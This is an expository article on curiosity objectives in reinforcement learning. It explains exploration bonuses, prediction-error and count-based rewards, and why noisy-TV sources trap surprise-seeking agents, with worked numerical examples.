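# Curiosity objectives in reinforcement learning and the noisy-TV problem

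## Why an agent needs a reason to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Curiosity objectives are formulas that add to that score or replace it, so that the program explores even where exploring would otherwise earn it nothing. Computer scientists have proposed many since the early 1990s. In their best-known failure, the noisy-TV problem, a program that earns points for surprise stays in front of a screen of random static, which remains surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it. A broader question is whether a formula can capture curiosity at all.

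### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a particular cell of a maze, and takes an action, such as moving north. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent often sees only part of the state, such as the walls directly ahead, and what it sees is called its observation. The agent acts according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given the state or observation.

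The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of its future rewards. In most work later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the agent becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1 (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 now, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth less than 0.00003. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

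An agent that has found a way to earn reward must choose between repeating it (exploitation) and trying something else that might earn more (exploration). The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the best record so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks one at random. This works well enough when rewards are dense, meaning that almost every action brings some feedback, but many problems have sparser rewards.

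### A maze with one reward

In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, suppose the way out passes 20 forks, each with two branches, and a wrong turn at any of them ends the attempt and returns the agent to the entrance. An agent that chooses at random gets out with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, so it needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward, and each additional fork doubles that number. Before that first reward, every attempt returns zero, whether it failed at the first fork or the nineteenth, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

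*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how wasteful random exploration is when reward is sparse. A diver starts in the upper left corner of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest lies in the lower right corner, and the diver reaches it only by moving right at every step. The agent has two buttons, and the one that moves the diver right varies from cell to cell, so the agent cannot learn to keep pressing the same one. An agent acting at random needs 2ᴺ attempts on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50 (the paper gives "over a quintillion", nearly a thousand times too many).

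Yet an agent can solve the grid within 50 attempts if it remembers which button means "right" in every cell it has tried, presses that button whenever it knows it, and guesses only in new cells. The difference between 50 attempts and a quadrillion comes entirely from how the agent explores. Osband and colleagues also add a tiny penalty for each move to the right. This makes the problem harder for an agent that follows its own record, because until it reaches the chest, it has only been penalized for moving right.

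Experiments on small chains of this kind support the arithmetic. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a purely random policy solved a chain of length 11 within 5,000 attempts, while ε-greedy managed only length 8. ε-greedy did worse because it has no useful record to follow before the first reward arrives, so it just explores at random less often. The paper's proposed method, which starts the agent off with a varied set of prior guesses, solved length 17, where random action would need about 131,000 attempts on average.

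A maze that lets the agent turn back is easier to explore at random than one that ends the episode after a wrong turn, but random moves still tend to cancel each other out. In a corridor 100 cells long, an agent that steps back and forth at random takes roughly 10,000 steps to reach the far end. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the same problem in open space, where an ε-greedy agent hovers around its starting point because its behaviour is not consistent from one moment to the next.

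The standard example from an actual game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari title set in a labyrinth of 99 rooms. To get the first reward, a key, the player must follow a precise path along ladders and ropes and jump over a skull. Random play gets the key about once in 500,000 attempts, according to an estimate by Tim Salimans and Richard Chen cited in *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel's (2023) philosophy lectures on curiosity.

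Aubret and colleagues point out that a designer who gives the agent a small reward for each step closer to the exit must already know the shortest path, which amounts to solving the maze. Hand-written hints like this also have a record of producing unintended behaviour. A more general reward that needs no knowledge of the task would be preferable.

### Adding a reward for exploring

The usual answer is to add a second reward to the first:

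r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward comes from the environment or the task, such as the 1 at the exit. The intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, is a number that the agent computes from its own experience, for example from how unfamiliar a place is. A curiosity objective is any formula for that number meant to make the agent explore. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the theory takes the reward signal as given and does not specify what produces it. The same learning algorithm therefore runs on either kind of reward, and the difficulty lies in choosing the formula.

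The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic reward. At β = 0 the agent wanders the maze as it did without a bonus. If β is very small, the bonus may be too weak to guide it. If β is large, exploring can yield more reward than reaching the exit. Suppose some corner of the maze yields an intrinsic reward of 0.5 at every step, forever. With γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, or 50β after weighting. The exit gives a reward of 1, once. For any β above 0.02, the best policy is to stay in the corner forever.

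So a bonus can change which policy is best, and Yuan gives the condition that guarantees it will not. Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. If the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), the best policies are the same with or without the bonus. Such bonuses cancel along a path, except for the contributions of the two ends, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Curiosity formulas generally do not have this form. Most of them rely instead on the idea that the bonus for a place should shrink as the agent gets to know it, until only the extrinsic reward is left. Whether it does shrink depends on the formula and the place.

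Aubret and colleagues weight the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separately and note that either weight can be zero. Usually, curiosity is an aid. In a maze, for example, the aim is to reach the exit, and the curiosity bonus is meant to help the agent get there sooner. If the extrinsic weight is zero, curiosity is the only objective, and the agent gets no credit for reaching the exit. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software framework for comparing intrinsic rewards, tests both uses. Its experiments include *Super Mario Bros.* with the game's own rewards switched off, and tasks with rare rewards, such as a grid world with a locked door and five Atari games known to be hard to explore.

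The two uses need different measures of success. When there is a task, researchers can use the extrinsic score to judge whether the bonus helped. Without a task, they commonly measure how much of the environment the agent reached. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses both measures, counting the places an agent visits in a 3D maze and the points it scores in Atari games. Reaching many places is not obviously valuable in itself. The case for it is that an agent that has explored freely learns skills it can use on later tasks, so Barto argues for judging such agents over whole collections of tasks. In both uses, a gap between two published scores may have little to do with the methods' formulas, because the methods are sensitive to implementation details, as the *RLeXplore* experiments were partly designed to show.

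### Noise and ignorance

Many curiosity objectives start from a world model, the agent's learned predictor of what it will observe next, given its situation and its action. To train the model, the agent predicts, acts, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. This gives the agent a running record of what it failed to predict, which is a natural source of intrinsic reward.

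Predictions fail for two different reasons. One is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many tosses the agent has seen. The other is learnable uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with data. An unread page is unpredictable at first, but one careful reading removes most of the uncertainty, and after a few more the reader can say what comes next.

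Prediction error usually mixes ignorance with noise. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the agent begins by forecasting 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25, the same as with a fair coin. Once it has watched enough tosses to forecast 0.7, its average error falls to 0.21 and stays there, so 0.04 of the original error came from ignorance and 0.21 from noise. At the start, the agent can't tell the bent coin from the fair one by the size of its error, which is a large part of why curiosity is hard to formalise. Hou and colleagues write the next observation as the sum of a part that follows from the state and the action and a part that is pure noise. The agent sees only the sum, and they describe telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart as extremely challenging.

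A page in cipher is a harder case. It has a pattern, so it is not noise, but a reader without the key may make no progress on it for years. When deciding how to spend the next hour, that reader might as well treat it as a series of coin flips.

### Berlyne and Schmidhuber

The idea that exploring could be its own reward came from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, a leading theory traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Animals repeatedly behaved in ways the theory could not explain. Barto describes rats that crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to have been learned by association with food or safety.

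Berlyne also suggested that novelty, surprise and complexity were among the things that provoke curiosity. He thought that moderate amounts attract most, and that a stimulus can be too novel to be rewarding. He distinguished perceptual curiosity, the attraction to a new sight or sound, from epistemic curiosity, the wish for knowledge, which he took to be specifically human. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a review of the neuroscience, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) find that boundary blurry and report that no single definition of curiosity has been generally accepted since.

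Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". He had earlier proposed rewarding the agent whenever its world model was wrong. As the model learned, its errors would shrink, and the agent would grow "bored" and move on to something it could not yet predict. The 1991 paper already notes that this fails in an environment with real randomness, where the errors never shrink and the agent fixes on the parts that are inherently unpredictable. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the model's predictions, an approach now known as learning progress. He added this reward to any external reward, which is the sum given above with β set to 1.

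A formula of this kind should meet three criteria. First, it should ignore what the agent cannot learn. It should stop rewarding attention to the fair coin, preferably soon, so that the agent has more time for the maze. Second, the agent should be able to compute it from its own experience. A formula that requires the environment's true rules is useless to an agent that is exploring to discover them, and one that is exact on paper may need an approximation that behaves differently. Third, it should pick out what is worth learning. The position of every crack in the maze's walls can be learned, but an agent could spend a very long time learning it without getting any closer to the exit.

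## Rewarding prediction error, and how a noisy television captures the agent

Prediction error is the easiest curiosity objective to compute, because any agent that trains a world model produces it as a by-product. Rewarding the agent for its errors works as long as it learns from them, and the noisy-TV problem arises when it doesn't.

### The loop, step by step

1. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action.
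2. The world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.
3. The agent carries out the action and observes what actually follows.
4. The program measures how far the prediction was from the outcome and gives the agent that error as intrinsic reward.
5. The program trains the world model on the outcome, so that it would predict the same thing better next time, and trains the policy to take well-rewarded actions more often.

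The reward in step 4 depends on the model as it was before it learned from this outcome. The formula has no term for boredom, which arises only because the model's predictions improve.

When the model assigns probabilities to outcomes, the usual measure of its error is surprisal:

r = −log₂ p(what happened)

An outcome the model gave probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. At probability 1/4 the surprisal is 2 bits, at 1/1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at 1 it is 0. Images have far too many possible outcomes to list, so most systems predict one image, or a list of numbers describing it, and reward the agent with the squared distance between the prediction and the actual result. If outcomes are assumed to scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, the surprisal is this squared distance times a constant, plus another constant.

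### Schmidhuber's first design

Schmidhuber published the scheme in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), which his paper on learning progress from the same year cites and corrects. It followed the principle in the list above, but less directly. According to the later paper, the world model was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. An additional output learned to predict the size of the model's own error, and the controller, which chooses actions, learned to maximize that output. The controller therefore aimed at errors that the network predicted, whereas the simple loop rewards errors after they happen.

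Having the forecast inside the network made the controller easier to train, because the program could trace how a small change in an action would change the forecast error and adjust the controller accordingly. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Schmidhuber did not implement the curiosity idea in the first paper.

Rewarding prediction error relies on the assumption that the model will improve wherever its error is high. Looking back in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber writes that the scheme assumed this "implicitly and optimistically". The assumption fails when the error comes from randomness or from the model's computational limits.

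The assumption is harmless in some settings. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Unsupervised Minimax*, describes the scheme as a game in which the controller maximises the error that the model minimises. He argues that generative adversarial networks are a special case. These are image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network, which is trained to tell real images from generated ones. Here the environment only reports whether an image belongs to the training set. It always gives the same answer for the same image, so the controller has no randomness to exploit.

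### Choosing what to predict

If the loop is implemented literally, the model has to predict every pixel of the next image. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the error stays high and the agent stays curious about the leaves, even though they don't affect anything it does.

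"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sorts the things that change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver, and things it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as moving leaves. Curiosity should cover the first two groups and ignore the third. Writing such a filter by hand for every environment would be laborious, so the paper introduces the intrinsic curiosity module, a network that learns one.

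The module has three parts. An encoder, written φ, turns an observation into a short list of numbers called features. In their experiments it reduced the last four frames of the game, 7,056 pixels in all, to 288 numbers. The inverse model receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The forward model receives the features from before, together with the action, and predicts the features that will come after. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

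r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(next observation) − actual φ(next observation)‖²

The factor η scales the reward, as the weight β does in the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.

The guessing task determines what the encoder keeps. To distinguish "turned left" from "moved forward", the features must record how the walls shifted. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so training does not push the encoder to record their positions. The forward model never has to predict what the features leave out, and the agent gets no reward for it. The guessing task also prevents a degenerate solution. An encoder trained only to make the forward model's predictions accurate could map every observation to the same 288 numbers, which would make prediction perfect and curiosity zero.

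The filter does not quite match the three groups. An approaching vehicle matters a lot to the agent, but its position is little help in guessing which action the agent just took, so training on the guessing task does little to make the encoder record it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn that features learned by inverse dynamics, as the guessing task is called, may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

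Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze built in the game *Doom*, with nine rooms and a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, an agent with the module learned quickly, as did one whose world model predicted raw pixels, but an agent without curiosity failed. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in two runs out of three and the pixel version in none. When the researchers replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so extra reward alone did not explain the improvement.

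They also replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The agent with the module still got a perfect score. The pixel version, which had solved the task without the noise, did much worse.

Without any reward from the game, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable, so staying alive earns more curiosity reward. The agent got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

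Boredom also reduced performance. An agent trained on the first level covered a mean distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after additional training there with curiosity as the only reward. It could not get past one spot, and everything before that spot had become predictable. With almost no reward left to learn from, its policy slowly decayed.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

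Burda, Pathak and colleagues tested prediction-error curiosity at a much larger scale, on 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two physics simulations (an ant-like robot and a juggling task), a two-player version of *Pong*, and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments the agents received no extrinsic reward, and the researchers used the game's score only to measure afterwards how well the agents had played.

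The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal, which can reveal a good deal about the score. In some games, such as *Breakout*, an agent rewarded one point for every step it survives will score highly without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, dying is just a transition back to the starting screen. The agent has seen that screen many times and predicts it well, so it avoids dying because the screen gives it little curiosity reward.

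They compared four kinds of features for the model to predict:

- raw pixels;
- the output of a network with random weights that never change;
- the code from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images so that it can rebuild them;
- features learned by inverse dynamics, as in the curiosity module.

Raw pixels did badly in every environment. The autoencoder worked but was unstable. The frozen random network did surprisingly well, probably because its features never change during training, which gives the forward model a fixed target. In 75% of the Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random. Agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse dynamics beat random features in only 55% of games, but the learned features transferred better to new levels of *Mario*.

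In some games the curious agents not only beat random button presses but achieved scores comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In *Breakout*, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent collects points as a side effect of making such patterns. An agent trained on 2,048 copies of *Mario* at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

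Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents often score well without being told the score partly because of how games are designed. Designers are good at laying out a curriculum, so players who do well keep meeting new things, and an agent that seeks new things therefore tends to do well. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, for example by comparing designed worlds with undesigned ones. The exceptions also fit the explanation. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent learned to prolong the rallies, and its score levelled off while the games kept getting longer. If the explanation is right, we can infer little from success in video games about how curiosity would fare where nobody has arranged for the interesting path to be the useful one.

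Curiosity also helped when the agent had a task. In a 3D maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one, an agent with only the extrinsic reward did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. The evidence is weaker for five Atari games with rare rewards. The main text reports an improvement in four, but according to the appendix the differences were not large and the balance between the extrinsic and curiosity rewards had not been tuned.

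### A television in the maze

Schmidhuber described the flaw in 1991 without mentioning a television. Pathak and colleagues credit Schmidhuber (2010) with the example of an agent watching a screen of white noise. In 2018, Burda and colleagues called the noisy-TV problem a common thought experiment. The name now refers to any endless source of unpredictable, meaningless observations that captures an agent rewarded for surprise or novelty.

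Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in any of their games, so they built an environment to produce it. They went back to the nine-room maze, added a television, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent received both the curiosity reward and an extrinsic reward for reaching the goal.

The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-dynamics features, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently. These agents had a reward in the last room, which gave them a reason to leave the television that an agent driven only by curiosity would lack.

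The result for random features is expected, because a frozen network passes on whatever is in the image, including the television picture. Inverse-dynamics features were supposed to filter such things out, and they had coped with white noise over 40% of the view. In the maze, however, the agent has a remote control, so its actions change the picture and the features don't filter it out.

In the white-noise test, the noise changed at every step whatever the agent did, so it gave no clue to the action. In the maze, the television picture changes because the agent switches the channel. The agent's other actions are moving forward, turning left or right, and doing nothing. If the view of the room stays still from one step to the next, a changed picture means the agent switched the channel, and an unchanged one means it probably did nothing. A network that has to guess the action can only tell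 these two cases apart by looking at the screen.

The network that guesses actions also needs features that record much of what is on the screen. Suppose the television shows one of 16 pictures at random, and the features record only whether a picture is bright or dark, with eight pictures of each kind. Half of all channel changes then leave the features unchanged, so they look the same as doing nothing. Features that distinguish all 16 pictures miss only the one change in 16 that brings up the same picture again. Training the network to guess actions therefore encourages the features to identify the picture. The forward model must then predict the next picture, which is random, so its error gives the agent a steady reward.

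The filter removes noise that the agent can't control but lets through noise that the agent causes. Pathak and colleagues had written that their agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. This is true of leaves, but not of a television with a remote control, which the agent can use to generate reward at any time.

### Surprisal is information gain plus noise

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), which asks which curiosity rewards a pretrained sequence model can supply, states the exact cause of the trap as a theorem. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, h for everything the agent has observed so far, and s for the next observation. The theorem assumes an ideal learner that assigns a probability to each possible θ, predicts s by averaging over the possible θ according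 to those probabilities, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

For any θ, the surprisal of s splits into two parts:

−log p(s | h) = log [ p(s | h, θ) / p(s | h) ] − log p(s | h, θ)

This is only algebra, since the two terms containing p(s | h, θ) cancel. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h), the factor by which seeing s changed the agent's belief in θ. Now average both sides over the agent's current beliefs about θ, and over the observations that each θ would produce. The result is

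expected surprisal = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

The first term is the expected information gain, how much the observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The second is the entropy of the noise, the expected surprisal that would remain even if the agent already knew θ.

A coin toss shows how surprisal divides into noise and information gain. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair and that it has two heads. It predicts heads with probability 3/4, and its expected surprisal on the first toss is about 0.81 bits. The noise is 1 bit if the coin is fair and zero if it has two heads, which averages 0.5 bits. The other 0.31 bits are information gain. If the first toss comes up tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has nothing more to learn about it. Each further toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the expected reward for tossing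 the coin has risen from 0.81 to 1.

However long the agent explores, the total information it can expect to gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty about θ, which is 1 bit for the coin. The noise term has no such limit, because it does not shrink as the agent learns θ and is added again at every step. In a world without noise, that term is zero, so surprisal and information gain are the same on average. This helps explain why prediction error works well in so many video games. In a noisy world, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually get most of its reward from noise.

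### A hall with eight doors and a television

An agent stands in a hall with eight closed doors and a television. At each step it looks either behind one door or at the television. Behind each door is a picture that never changes, drawn independently from four equally likely options. The television shows one of 16 pictures, chosen at random for each look. The agent knows these rules, remembers everything it sees, and receives the surprisal of each look as its reward.

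The first time the agent opens a door, the picture behind it had probability 1/4, so the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After that the agent knows the picture, and opening the same door again gives no reward. All eight doors together give 16 bits. Every look at the television gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 100 looks give 400 bits.

| | First look | Each later look | Total available | Information gain | Noise |
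| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One door | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| All eight doors | 2 bits each | 0 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits | 0 bits |
| Television, 100 looks | 4 bits | 4 bits | 400 bits | 0 bits | 400 bits |

With 100 looks, an agent that opens every door once and then watches the television collects 16 + 92 × 4 = 384 bits. An agent that watches the television from the start collects 400 bits, so it scores higher even though it never opens a door and learns nothing.

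An extrinsic reward does not easily fix this, for the same reason as in the maze with the endlessly rewarding corner. If the hall had an exit that gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, watching television forever would give a return of 400β at a discount factor of 0.99, so for any β above 0.0025 the best policy would be to ignore the exit.

The television keeps the agent from learning when its noise gives more reward than learning does. In the hall, a look at the screen gives twice as much reward as opening a new door, and reopening an old one gives none. If the television showed only two pictures, each look would give 1 bit, so the agent would open all eight doors first, at 2 bits each, and settle in front of the screen only when there was nothing left to learn.

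### The same trap without randomness

The hall agent is an ideal learner, and actual world models are not. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its environment, or an agent that sees only part of the state can produce exactly the same problem in a world with no randomness at all. The arithmetic is similar. If outcomes occur with probabilities p and the model predicts them with probabilities q, then

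expected surprisal = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the outcomes, and D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when they match. In a deterministic world H(p) is zero, so the agent's whole reward comes from D(p‖q) and fades as the model learns. If the model cannot learn the pattern, D(p‖q) does not shrink, and it keeps rewarding the agent just as noise would.

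Limited memory is enough to cause this. If the television in the hall instead repeated the pictures A, B, A, C in a fixed order, nothing about it would be random, and an agent that remembered the last two pictures would soon predict every picture correctly and earn nothing. An agent that remembered only the last picture would know that A always follows B and C. But after A it would see B half the time and C the other half and could not tell which was coming, so it would earn 1 bit on every second look. That is about 50 bits in 100 looks, more than three times the total reward from all the doors.

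The same goes for the page in cipher, or for a screen of numbers from a computer's random-number generator, which follow a fixed rule that the model has no realistic chance of discovering. So removing the randomness from an environment does not make prediction error a safe reward. Its safety depends on whether this particular model, with its memory and view of the world, can learn to predict what it sees in the time available.

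## Rewarding rarely seen states: visit counts, random networks and memory

A program can also reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. This requires a record of where the agent has been, but no prediction of what happens next. A random event can then stop earning reward, because the agent eventually sees every outcome many times. How soon that happens depends on how many outcomes there are and which observations count as the same.

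### Counting visits

In a small world the program can keep an exact table of visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a method of this kind that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonuses. Whenever the agent estimates what an action is worth, it adds

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

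where N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred.

The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the typical error in an average does too. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After n tries, the agent's average is typically off by about 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 tries and 0.005 after 10,000. With a suitable β, the average plus the bonus is therefore rarely below the true value. When an agent follows these optimistic estimates, either the action it picks is as good as estimated, or the agent learns that it isn't and lowers the estimate. This is why theorists can prove limits on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy after a finite time.

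A bonus that shrinks as fast as β/N, or faster, cannot ensure near-optimal behaviour, according to a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that Bellemare and colleagues cite. With β = 1, a β/N bonus is only 0.0001 after 10,000 tries, while the average is typically off by 0.005. An agent that had bad luck with a good action might therefore never try it again.

### Counts in the hall

In the same hall with eight doors and a television, suppose the agent now earns a bonus of 1/√N for seeing a picture for the Nth time. Looking behind a door earns 1 the first time and 0.71 the second. The first look at the television also earns 1, but later looks may repeat one of its 16 pictures, so their expected bonus is below 1. An agent that always chooses the largest expected bonus therefore opens all eight doors within its first nine looks.

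After 1,600 looks at the television, the agent has seen each of the 16 pictures about 100 times, and the bonus has fallen to about 0.1. In the long run the agent still directs about two thirds of its looks at the television, because there are 16 pictures to see there and only eight behind the doors. But the bonus keeps falling everywhere, so a task reward eventually outweighs it. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and an exit worth 1, the agent leaves after about 2,400 looks, whereas the agent rewarded for surprisal never left at that weight.

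Now suppose the television shows 64 pixels, each black or white at random. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pictures, about 18 quintillion, and the chance of any repeat in 1,600 looks is less than one in ten trillion. Almost every look therefore shows a new picture, and the bonus stays at 1. Opening a new door also gives a bonus of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the door. It gets a total bonus of 100 from 100 looks, even if it never opens a door.

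If the program counted looks at the television instead of pictures, the bonus after 1,600 looks would be 1/√1,600 = 0.025, however random the screen. Counting actions in this way works if the hall is a single state. But if the picture is part of the state, as it is for an agent that sees through a camera, every new picture starts a new state in which the agent has tried nothing. Protection against noise therefore depends on the choice of what to count, which the formula does not specify.

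### Pseudo-counts

In a video game, the exact screen almost never repeats, because an enemy has moved a few pixels or the clock has changed, so nearly every screen has a visit count of zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that treats similar screens as partly the same.

They start from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image according to the images it has seen so far. Write ρ for the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ for the probability just after the model has trained on it once more. If the model simply kept a tally, an image seen N times in n would have ρ = N/n, and one more sighting would make it (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues require the same of any density model, with an unknown count N̂ and an unknown total n̂:

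ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting that into the second and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model gives an image probability 0.02 and raises it to 0.03 after seeing the image once more, the pseudo-count is N̂ = 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, so the image is about as familiar as one seen twice. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The count is larger for a familiar image because seeing it again barely changes its probability. The agent's bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for a completely new image.

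The researchers checked the estimate on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, though it was only a fraction of that number. This happened even though the cars were in different places at each crossing.

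Pseudo-counts can also lower the bonus for some static that exact counts keep treating as new. Suppose a density model learns only how often each of the television's 64 pixels is white. After n looks, a new picture has a pseudo-count of about n/64, because it resembles the earlier static. After 1,600 looks the pseudo-count is about 25, and the bonus is 0.2 instead of 1. Larger screens take much longer. For static of 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, the image format used in the Atari experiments, the same arithmetic gives a pseudo-count of 100 only after about 1.2 million looks.

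*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the first simple density model with a neural network, lists two of the conditions a density model must meet. Training on an image must never lower the probability the model gives it, and the model must learn more slowly over time. If every sighting changed the model by the same proportion, the pseudo-count would level off however often the image came back.

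Bellemare and colleagues also connect counting with information gain. They prove that, for a learner that averages over many candidate density models, the information gained from an observation is at most 1/N̂ and at most 1/√N̂. A count bonus is therefore at least as large as a bonus for immediate information gain, and they conclude from Kolter and Ng's proof that an information-gain bonus makes an agent explore too little. Because the count bonus is only an upper bound, a large one does not show that the agent has learned much. The information gained also concerns how often images appear, not directly what the agent's actions do.

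The agent with pseudo-counts drew attention for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, it learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. The researchers also tried the bonus with a second learning algorithm on 60 Atari games. That algorithm failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

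### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get a novelty signal without estimating any probabilities. They set up two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. These numbers have no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list. The program trains the second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The intrinsic reward is the copying error:

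r_intrinsic = ‖predictor(observation) − target(observation)‖²

A neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more like them. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

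They list four reasons why a prediction can go wrong:

- the predictor has seen too few similar examples;
- the answer is random;
- the predictor lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer;
- training fails to find the best predictor available.

Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the second because the target's output is fixed by the current observation, and the third because the designer can make the predictor large enough to reproduce the target exactly. The method also avoids the problem of the television repeating pictures A, B, A, C, which trapped an agent with a short memory, because the agent no longer has to predict the next picture.

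Although the target's output is a fixed function of the image, the images themselves can still be random, and the agent is still rewarded for novel ones. A coin has only two faces, so once the predictor has learned to copy the target's output for both, tossing the coin earns almost no reward. The same is true of a television with 16 pictures. But a screen of fresh static is an image the predictor has never trained on, so its error shrinks only as far as training on old static generalizes to new static.

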